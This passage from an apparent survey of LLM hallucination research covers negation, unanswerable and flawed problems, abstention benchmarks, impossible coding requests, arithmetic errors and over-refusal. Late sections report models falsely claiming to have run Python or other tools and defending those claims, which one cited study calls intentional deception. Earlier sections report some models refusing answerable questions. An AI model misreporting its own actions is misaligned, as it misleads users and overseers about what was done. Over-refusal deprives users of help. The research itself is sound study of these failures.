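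The way the pairs were made may be partly responsible. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the hallucinated answer is "Sydney is the capital". Adding "not" gives "Sydney is not the capital", which is true but doesn't answer the question. A model may flag this reply because it is odd. A better test would include negated answers that people would actually give, such as "No, the museum is not open on Mondays".

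Giving the models more worked examples, having them write out their reasoning, and directly editing their stored knowledge did not consistently improve their performance. With written reasoning, Llama-3-8B still scored about 51% on the negated texts in these three groups. All four models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Seo and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

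### Tests on models from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested much more recent models, though none included GPT-6-Astra or Opus 5.5, the models that rejected every impossible engineering problem in Yang and Wang's test. The three studies' results seem to conflict.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions about facts, fictional worlds and pictures, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each, which produced 105,048 pairs. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city would be a correct reply. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and the six open-weight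 models in 37% to 71%.

Each repeat is a false answer from a model that had just given the right fact. For the open-weight models, repeats were more common when the model had been more confident in its first answer. If the model used its knowledge to work out what to exclude, one would expect repeats to be less common when it was more confident.

Whether this makes negation a trigger depends on which questions are counted. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52% of the original questions correctly and failed on 48%. A model that doesn't know the capital will rarely fail the negated version, because its wrong guess is now a right answer. Almost all the errors come from the questions it knew. GPT-5.6 Luna disregarded "not" on about 52% of those, which is about 27% of all the questions. Adding "not" therefore lowered its overall failure rate from about 48% to about 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same rough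 calculation gives a fall from 46% to 22%.

The overall rate fell because the negated questions are much easier, so this comparison isn't a fair test either. A model that named a random city would be right nearly every time, so 27% is a poor result. The questions are also strange, since few people would ask what is "by no means the capital of India". A model may reasonably treat the negation as a mistake and answer the question without it.

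Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, kept the logic the same and changed the wording of the question. In a typical prompt, they told the model that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The correct answer is yes. When they asked "Is it false that…?" instead, the correct answer was no. Among 29 models, accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. Accuracy depended a lot on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "Is it incorrect that…?", or the word "not", as in "Is it not correct that…?"

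Such gaps may be due more to English usage than to the models. The scoring rule counts "no" as the correct answer to "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" But many English speakers would hear the question as an invitation to agree and answer "yes, it is". Hasan and colleagues note this reading for questions such as "Is it not probable that…?" A model that answers "yes" on this reading has understood the inference but is marked wrong. Many of the models also had a general preference for "yes" or for "no", even in prompts without negation.

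The best results come from Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, who wrote logic puzzles in which the meaning of "not" has to be spelled out. In one of their examples, *a* is true if *b* is true, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. If *b* is true, then *c* must be false, so *d* is true, so *b* is false. Assuming that *b* is false leads to a contradiction in the same way. Whether *a* is true depends on the rule for such loops:

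- On one reading, *a* is undefined.
- If *a* only has to be true in at least one consistent solution, the answer is no, because there are none.
- If *a* has to be true in every consistent solution, the answer is yes, for the same reason.
- Under the fourth reading, which follows a step-by-step search for a proof, the search never ends.

The main test had 120 puzzles, each posed under all four readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every one right. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 95%, and in most of its errors it recognised that the loop was undefined but still answered "false". Three open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading, and often changed their answers when Bao and colleagues changed only the order of the rules.

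Claude Sonnet 5 was tested both here and by Yoon and colleagues. It followed "not" without error through puzzles with up to eight nested negations, so it can evidently work with negation, but it repeated the excluded answer in 40% of the factual cases. The difference may arise because the puzzles require a model to work through the rules, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" immediately triggers a familiar answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this explanation for open-weight models, which produced sentences like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Part of each model responded correctly to the negation, but another part that favoured the familiar word overrode it. This finding also counts against Asher and Bhar's view that the fault lies in how models represent "not".

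Nobody has yet tested these models on natural questions with and without "not" that are equally difficult and have the same answer, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

### Names, numbers and adjectives

In *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) claim more broadly that five features of a question reliably trigger hallucination: modifiers, named entities, numbers, negation and exceptions (questions about special cases, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature). They tested Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and counted a factually incorrect answer as a hallucination.

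The table gives error rates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The number of questions with each feature is calculated from the published percentages, which imply 500 questions in total, although the published description of the method mentions 100.

| Feature | Questions | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | 478 | 89.1% | 95.0% | 86.2% |
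| Named entities | 182 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Numbers | 50 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Negation | 24 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Exceptions | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% | 90.7% |

All five features have very high rates, but almost any other feature of these questions would too, because Gemma models got most of them wrong whatever the wording. Lamba and colleagues count adjectives, adverbs and verbs as modifiers, so about 96% of the questions contain one, and the rate in the first row is close to the base rate for the whole set. There is no separate figure for questions without any of the five features.

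Compared with the first row, negation raises the error rate very little. The smallest model got 22 of the 24 negated questions wrong, and at its rate for modifiers it would have got about 21 wrong. For the largest model, the difference is about two questions. Only 10 questions in the second test set, HaluEval, contain a negation. The two smaller models each got 7 of them wrong, a lower rate than for questions with modifiers, and the largest got 8 wrong. With so few questions, none of these differences means much.

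Lamba and colleagues also report that negation and exceptions cause fewer problems than the other features when they sort the questions by length. They get this result because they change the denominator in that part of the analysis, dividing the wrong answers to negated questions by *all* questions of a given length. Few questions contain a negation, so the percentage is low even though the models got nearly all of the negated questions wrong.

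The error rate did differ by model size, falling from 79.0% for the smallest model to 63.9% for the largest, averaged over both test sets and three question formats. But without matched pairs, the data can't show which features of wording cause errors. Such pairs would be hard to write, since removing a name usually makes the question unanswerable.

Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, proposes another trigger, the forced combination of unrelated ideas. Sato asked six models how to begin a scientific prediction method that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. As a control, Sato used a prompt of almost the same length to ask for the similarities and differences between the two. OpenAI's o3 rated the replies from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation), and replies to the fused prompt scored significantly higher. Among the sample replies to that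 prompt, DeepSeek-R1's plan to match chemical elements to cards received a 9, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation that no such method could be scientific received a 2 or 3.

The comparison rests on one pair of prompts, and the 15 scores for each model come from only three replies, each rated five times. The control can also be answered truthfully, while the fused tarot prompt asks for a scientific method that can't exist. A third prompt, which combined mathematical tilings with traditional crafts, scored even lower than the control, so combining distant ideas isn't enough to cause the problem. The more likely cause is the tarot prompt's false premise, which the models that scored badly went along with.

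## Questions that have no answer

Some questions, like Sato's tarot prompt, can't be answered as asked, often for an ordinary reason such as a missing number. They are useful for testing hallucination because any definite answer is unsupported, however reasonable it sounds.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

The claim that uncertainty leads to hallucination can refer to three kinds of uncertainty. The model may lack a fact that other people know, such as a stranger's birthday. The question may lack information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Or the answer may be something nobody knows, such as who will win the World Cup in 2050.

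These situations call for different replies. A model that doesn't know a birthday can say so or look it up. It should ask the dog's owner how much the dog weighs, or give a formula (5 mg times the dog's weight in kilograms). For the World Cup, the model can only say that nobody knows yet.

Questions that have no answer are also easier to test than questions that only some models can answer. One model may know a birthday that another doesn't, so a researcher has to find out separately what each model knows. The same goes for problems that have an answer but are too hard for a particular model. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to say "I don't know" when they are likely to fail on such problems. But if a question lacks the information needed to answer it, no model can answer it, and a researcher can prove this in advance.

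### How to make a maths problem unanswerable

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, had two annotators edit school maths problems until they no longer had a single answer. They kept an edited problem only if three volunteers all agreed that it was unanswerable. This gave them 2,600 unanswerable problems, to which they added 2,600 answerable ones. The unanswerable problems are of five kinds (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

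| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key information missing | 32% | Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. What is their total? |
| Key information ambiguous | 49% | Jack got "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. How many more came after the morning than during it? |
| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | How many triangles of zero height and width fit in a 2-inch square? |
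| Unrelated object | 4% | Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells them at 60 cents each. What is his profit on each apple? |
| Question missing | 5% | A baker makes 13 cakes, sells 91 and buys 154. How many? |

Sun and colleagues deleted the length of a charity race from one problem. Suzanne's parents pledge $10 for her first kilometre and double the amount for each kilometre after that. In the original problem she runs 5 kilometres, so they pay 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = $310. For a race of *n* kilometres, they pay 10(2ⁿ − 1) dollars.

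If the problem doesn't give the race's length, it allows both a 3-kilometre race, which gives $70, and a 10-kilometre race, which gives $10,230. An amount follows from the problem only if it is right in every situation the problem allows, so no amount follows.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) defines such cases formally. Let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of answers to a question *Q* that the premises *P* entail. Removing a premise creates a missing-premise problem if this set had exactly one member before and doesn't have exactly one afterwards. For Suzanne's race, the set goes from {$310} to empty, because the remaining premises allow many amounts but entail none. The definition depends on what counts as an answer, though. If a formula is acceptable, the remaining premises still entail 10(2ⁿ − 1), so the problem has an answer.

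Sun and colleagues tested 31 models, all from 2023 or earlier, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable problems that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4 scored highest, with 85.2%, while five volunteers averaged 93.2% on a sample of 200 problems. A program that called every problem unanswerable would score 66.7%, only 18.5 points below GPT-4. The prompt told GPT-4 to look for missing or ambiguous information, so its score doesn't show how often it would point out a gap without being warned.

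### Abstention across many kinds of question

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, including the one by Sun and colleagues, and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions along with answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues group the questions by the reason for abstaining: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

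Abstention here includes any reply that avoids a direct answer, even if it only adds caveats or answers part of the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

The models did best on questions that nobody can answer, with nearly perfect recall on one set of them. They did much worse in the other groups, and on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained. One plausible reason is that a question about the unknowable can often be recognised by its subject, while a maths problem with a number missing looks like many complete ones. Average recall barely changed across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

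Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One was s1.1 32B, built from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and the other was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in maths and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. Each pair shares an underlying model, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the drop.

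The test limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and then forced an answer, which could have cut some models off before they abstained. But when Kirichenko and colleagues varied the limit for s1.1 between 512 and 4,096 tokens, more reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions without improving abstention, and on the problems by Sun and colleagues abstention got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct final answers pushes models towards definite replies. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

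Both kinds of model abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) described the situations in which they shouldn't answer. Refusals of answerable questions didn't rise much. A model that abstains on the right questions when prompted must be able to recognise at least some of them, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

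Prompts had an even larger effect in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on robot control. A defensive prompt raised the abstention rate of GPT 5.4 Mini from about 12% to 82%, and that of Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview from about 19% to 92%. Part of the failure to abstain seems to come from a default assumption that every request makes sense.

### Long reasoning about missing premises

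Fan and colleagues tested how reasoning models use the extra tokens they generate by asking DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of *a*?" with no other information. The model reasoned for several minutes, wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

The study's largest test used 582 matched pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The second version in each pair had one number removed. A reply counted as an abstention only if it identified the missing premise and then declined to answer or asked for it.

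| Model | Average tokens, complete problem | Average tokens, number missing | Abstained when number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen2.5-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

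All six models abstained on fewer than 2% of the complete problems, so they weren't refusing at random. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, but most of them abstained less often than the ordinary models. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack genuine critical thinking. That is too broad, since o1 abstained slightly more often on these problems than any of the ordinary models did. However, one ordinary model, Gemma 2 27B, did better than o1 on two of the three other sets of problems.

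The reasoning models often detected the missing premise early, but then went back over the question, generated guesses about what the user might have meant and expressed doubt about their own conclusion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can detect unanswerable questions but fail to abstain. If so, many of these hallucinations occur even though the model has detected the missing premise.

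Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including newer ones such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They warned every model that information might be missing and told it to stop as soon as it noticed a gap. The reasoning models still did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the chat versions of the same models did better at abstaining. In the reasoning models, about the first quarter of the written reasoning was enough to identify what was missing.

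The evidence on length is weaker in this test, where the statistical analysis gave only an 85% probability that the reasoning models wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, and the 83 participants whose results they analysed took about as long on both kinds of question. People were better than every reasoning model at recognising unanswerable questions, but they had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a full reply.

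### Flawed problems at research level

Deleting a number from a problem creates an artificial gap, and real questions have less tidy flaws. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used flaws that arose by accident. They had invited mathematicians and students to write new problems for a benchmark, and rejected some for containing a contradiction, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. They used 99 of these rejected problems to test whether models refuse to answer.

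A model gets credit only for responding that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics counts as wrong, so answering "I don't know" every time would score zero. The table gives average scores over three attempts. For comparison, it also gives scores on 340 sound problems, mostly at graduate or research level. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

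| Model | Flawed problems recognised | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

Models that were better at solving hard problems weren't reliably better at recognising flawed ones. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest on the flawed problems but solved only a third as many sound ones as Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning didn't reliably help models recognise flawed problems either. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, the share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%. But the share of flawed problems it recognised at least once fell from 60.6% to 52.5%, a difference of eight problems.

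The test has no corrected versions of the flawed problems. GLM-5 may be good at finding flaws, or it may be quick to call any hard problem flawed. Counting how often each model wrongly called a sound problem ill-posed would help distinguish these explanations.

The scores are also probably out of date. The table lists Opus 4.5, and the much newer Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible engineering problem in Yang and Wang's test, though those problems were simpler than research mathematics.

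### Requests for impossible programs

In programming, a researcher can write a request that no program could satisfy and state exactly why. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that a model should not carry out as written. One asks for an exact count of the different items in a stream of data using a fixed amount of memory, which is mathematically impossible. Another asks the model to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. They also wrote 91 similar requests that a program could satisfy, and gave both sets to 17 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026.

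Under one definition, a code hallucination is code or a claim about code that has no basis, such as a call to an invented package. An error is an ordinary bug, not a hallucination, if a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing what it relies on.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the 270 impossible requests and refused 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. On the satisfiable requests, 5% of replies contained a hallucination, and only 1 of 1,547 was a refusal. Because the models almost never refused requests they could satisfy, avoiding needless refusals doesn't explain their low refusal rate on the impossible ones.

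About 66% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no warning. When asked about the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. In another 19% of hallucinations, the model warned that something was wrong but wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different problem without saying so.

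Claude Opus 4.6 assigned these labels. In a sample, it agreed with people on 94% of replies about whether the reply was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer, but on only 67% about the type of hallucination, so the 66% is a rough figure. The overall rate also depends on the definition, falling from 54% to about 44% if replies with a warning don't count as hallucinations.

Model size made much more difference for some requests than for others:

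| Hallucination rate | Up to 7 billion parameters | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible requests | 84% | 32% |
| Packages and features that don't exist | 88% | 61% |

A model can recognize some impossible requests by deducing that two requirements contradict each other, or by recalling a famous theorem that rules a program out. Requests for invented packages test a model's knowledge more than its reasoning, because it can't deduce from a plausible name that nobody ever published the package. That requires a fact about the world, which a search of the package registry would supply.

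Hallucination rates also varied with the package names and wording in a request. Models treated invented JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names as real 94% of the time, but did so for misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. They hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as work on internal documentation and 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so these last two rates come from different requests. Dasu and colleagues assigned the wordings more or less at random, which makes a real effect likely, but its size is uncertain. They estimate that the documentation wording raised the rate by 8 to 34 percentage points compared with the two wordings that sounded like personal questions.

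### Reasonable assumptions

Some problems that researchers call unanswerable have a good answer under a natural assumption. In one problem from Sun and colleagues, Molly gets a bike for her thirteenth birthday and rides 3 miles every day until she turns 16. Claude 2 assumed 365 days in a year and answered 3,285 miles. Sun and colleagues list this as a hallucination, apparently because the problem doesn't give the number of days in a year. But the only doubt is whether the three years include a leap day, which would add 3 miles.

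In another of their problems, a shop sells roughly 130 T-shirts at a discount of "more than" $8 on the usual price of $51. GPT-4 treated the discount as exactly $8 and answered about $5,590. A better answer would be that the shop took in less than about $5,590, which follows from the problem and is more useful than a refusal.

Tong and colleagues train a model on incomplete problems, giving it 1 point for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for answering with a formula and 0.3 for a plain refusal. The model loses 0.3 points for stating an assumption and then answering, and 1 point for making something up without saying so. This ranking suits Suzanne's race, where an assumed length could give $70 or $10,230, but it works poorly for Molly's bike ride, where "3,285 miles, assuming 365 days a year" is more helpful than asking how long a year is. A fairer rule would depend on how much the answer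 changes under other reasonable assumptions.

Such replies also make scores hard to compare. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats as abstention, so they could accept the reply about Molly, while Tong and colleagues would penalise it.

### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses to answer every question has 100% recall on the unanswerable ones, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They found that precision was generally high, but this may not hold for more recent models.

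*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the correct answer either present or replaced by a wrong one. When the correct answer was present, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol 0.2%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra would have looked very good at detecting questions without a correct option if the test had included only those, but it also abstained on most questions that had one.

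Some of its abstentions may have been justified, because a model that lacks an Arctic fact should abstain even if the right answer is on the list. To separate missing knowledge from missing answers, the experiment would need questions that each model is known to answer correctly when the right option is listed.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for agents. Its tasks come in pairs, one that the agent should carry out and one on which it should hold back. GPT-4o handled both correctly in 33.0% of pairs, GPT-5 in 49.6% and GPT-5.5 in 52.5%. Among pairs in which the model completed the task it should carry out, GPT-5 held back on the other task 66.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 59.8%. GPT-5.5's small overall lead therefore doesn't mean that it was better at holding back when it should.

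## Arithmetic and invented calculations

A calculation question contains everything needed to answer it, unlike a problem with a missing number, and has one right answer. A model can still go wrong in several ways. Suppose a user asks for 37 × 43, which is 1,591. If the model writes 37 × 40 + 37 × 3 = 1,480 + 101 = 1,581, it has made a slip, since 37 × 3 is 111. If it makes up the partial products instead of working them out, it has invented an intermediate result. If it writes "I ran this in Python and got 1,581" but ran nothing, it has also made a false claim about its own actions. If it remembers 1,591 from its training text but says it used long multiplication, its explanation is false even though the answer is right.

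Each of these failures takes different evidence to detect. Redoing the calculation reveals a slip. Missing steps may suggest an invented result but don't prove it, because a model can do short calculations without writing them down. A log of the tools a model used shows whether any code ran. Researchers have to measure what happens inside a model to find out how it actually reached an answer. Whether a slip counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, which would include a near miss such as 1,581.

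### Answering before calculating

*How language model hallucinations can snowball* examined what happens when a model answers before working through the problem. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. All 500 were, but GPT-3.5 answered "no" for 339 and GPT-4 for 374.

GPT-4 answered that 9,791 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9,763. When asked in a new session whether 9,791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751, GPT-4 correctly answered "no" both times.

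Proving that 9,791 is prime by trial division requires testing the 25 primes up to 97. GPT-4 nearly always began its reply with "yes" or "no", so it answered before writing out any of these tests. After answering "no", it gave false factors to justify the answer. The researchers call this snowballing. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a transformer can't solve such problems in a single step, but that work relies on unproved conjectures and applies only to numbers above some unspecified size.

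Two other tests used the same design. One listed 12 flights and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The other asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always "no". The third column shows how often a model rejected its own supporting claim when asked about it separately. The last column shows the errors when the question included "Let's think step by step".

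| Test and model | Wrong, out of 500 | Own false claim rejected | Wrong, out of 500, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 339 | 125 (37%) | 2 |
| Primes, GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (93%) | 37 |
| Flights, GPT-3.5 | 410 | 396 (97%) | 139 |
| Flights, GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94%) | 21 |
| Senators, GPT-3.5 | 153 | 98 (64%) | 0 |
| Senators, GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74%) | 0 |

The prime test is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that can't tell whether a number is prime will usually be right if it guesses "no", but the test included only primes, for which that guess is wrong. The follow-up question has the same problem. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that tended to say "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes. Adding composite numbers, and asking about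 some of their real factors, would have ruled this out.

The flight test doesn't have this flaw, because a habit of saying "no" can't explain both of GPT-4's replies. The model said "yes" when asked whether there was a route from city B to city E, and listed a flight from K to G, but it said "no" when asked directly whether that flight existed.

The step-by-step version of each question differs from the original by only one added sentence, so the two are close to a matched pair. GPT-4's errors on primes fell by 90%, so most of them came from answering too soon rather than from being unable to test a number. But snowballing persisted in 35 of the 37 remaining errors, where GPT-4 made a false claim that it could identify as false in isolation. Some right answers also rested on invalid steps.

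These results are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, which is the remedy that worked here.

### Word problems and matrices

In a word problem, a model also has to decide which calculations to do. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added a clause to school maths problems that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one such problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. If the problem added that 2 of the eggs were small, a model might subtract them and answer $14. Such clauses lowered accuracy by as much as 65% in tests of models up to OpenAI's o1-preview, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match patterns from their training text instead of reasoning formally. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of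 Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found that in Llama-3.3-70B the extra clause disrupted the choice of operations, not the calculation that followed, so a wrong answer of this kind may contain no arithmetic error. Amplifying a small set of the model's components corrected 51% of the failures. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the newest models still make this mistake.

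A test that names the operation removes this difficulty. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) gave ten models 660 problems about 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The models included o1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none could run code or use other tools.

The nine tasks ranged from adding the numbers on the diagonal to finding determinants and eigenvalues. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*. One standard method breaks a larger determinant down into 2×2 ones and combines them with alternating plus and minus signs. A 3×3 matrix needs 3 of these, a 4×4 matrix needs 12 and a 5×5 matrix needs 60. A larger matrix therefore requires more calculation but no new knowledge.

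Eigenvalues are the solutions of an equation formed from a determinant with an unknown in it. A larger matrix adds a second difficulty, because fifth-degree equations have no general formula like the one for quadratics.

Agarwal and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro find the first wrong step in each incorrect reply and label it, for example as a sign error, an arithmetic error or a misread number. A second run of Gemini checked the label. The "hallucination" label covered replies that made up a result or abandoned the calculation, not ordinary slips. The table covers 2,200 replies for each size.

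| | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, matrix multiplication | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Error rate, determinants | 1.4% | 20.2% | 53.0% |
| Error rate, eigenvalues | 24.0% | 74.3% | 98.7% |
| Wrong replies, all nine tasks | 100 | 394 | 662 |
| Wrong replies labelled hallucination | 17 | 107 | 312 |
| Share of hallucinations that abandoned the calculation | 0% | 80% | 89% |

Wrong replies were between six and seven times as common on the largest matrices as on the smallest, while hallucinations were 18 times as common. At 3×3, the models that hallucinated were still calculating but made up some result along the way. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same on a larger matrix when it correctly calculated an entry as −10 and then treated it as 0, which let it skip part of the work.

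When a model abandoned a calculation, it still gave an answer instead of abstaining. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote "Expanding gives:" and then, without showing any of the expansion, gave an equation with a coefficient of 77 instead of 99. Made-up results also rose, from 17 to 21 to about 33, but abandoned calculations increased much faster.

Some of these made-up answers would pass a quick check. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 unsupported guesses. Nine had the right sum, but only one had the right product, which must equal the determinant.

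The benchmark's main result is narrower than the totals suggest, because two tasks produced almost all of the hallucinations at 5×5. Eigenvalue problems accounted for 237 of the 312 and determinants for 72, while the other seven tasks produced only 3 in 1,400 replies. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a sharp threshold at 4×4, but three matrix sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep rise.

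The labels are also somewhat uncertain. They matched the researchers' labels on 93% of a sample of 593 replies, but Gemini labelled its own replies as well as those of the other models. It labelled 9 of its own 30 wrong replies at 5×5 as hallucinations, compared with 26 of o1's 29. Gemini may have hallucinated less, or its labels may have been biased in its own favour.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the number of operations was the obstacle. Five models that usually broke determinants into smaller ones had to use Gaussian elimination instead. This method subtracts multiples of one row from another until every number below the diagonal is 0, and then multiplies the numbers on the diagonal. It takes far fewer operations, but each step uses the results of the one before. It also often produces fractions, such as when a model has to subtract 17/3 of the first row from the third.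 On determinants they had previously got wrong, four of the models solved at most about 5%, and Mistral Large solved 27%. Most calculations had gone wrong by the fourth step.

The number of operations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Long chains of dependent steps are also hard, because an error in one fraction carries into every later step. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to limited working memory. Song and colleagues' survey cites related findings that earlier information interferes with the retrieval of later updates much more in models than in people. But the limit differs greatly between models. On 5×5 determinants, o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 50 right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6 and GPT-4o got none.

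### Claims to have run code

In the most common failure on 5×5 eigenvalue problems (205 cases), the model set up the right equation, described it as complex, and then presented eigenvalues as though they came from a program such as Python or WolframAlpha. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed a made-up factorisation to a computer algebra system. GPT-5.2 wrote valid Python code and then made up its output. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it was not allowed to use tools and then claimed to use one.

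In other replies, a careful reader could tell from the wording that no program had run. GPT-4o wrote "Let's assume we use a computational tool", and Qwen3-235B called its procedure "simulated". The numbers were still unsupported, but the models hadn't made a false claim about what they had done.

Transluce, an AI research lab, reported similar behaviour in April 2025 after testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so, and it defended these claims when users questioned them.

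Halstead and Westover discuss a related case with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They asked it for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have finished a task, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, sycophancy or deception, but that a reasoning model's chain of thought often shows that the deception is intentional. They suggest that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, may produce this behaviour, though they also consider other explanations.

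Whatever the cause, the user gets a false statement with no sign of doubt, but the cause matters to a developer choosing a fix. If a model invents a result because it can't do the calculation, giving it a working tool may be enough. If its training has rewarded it for seeming to complete tasks, it may still claim work it hasn't done in areas where no tool can help. A model's chain of thought can help distinguish these causes, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

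### Right answers with false explanations

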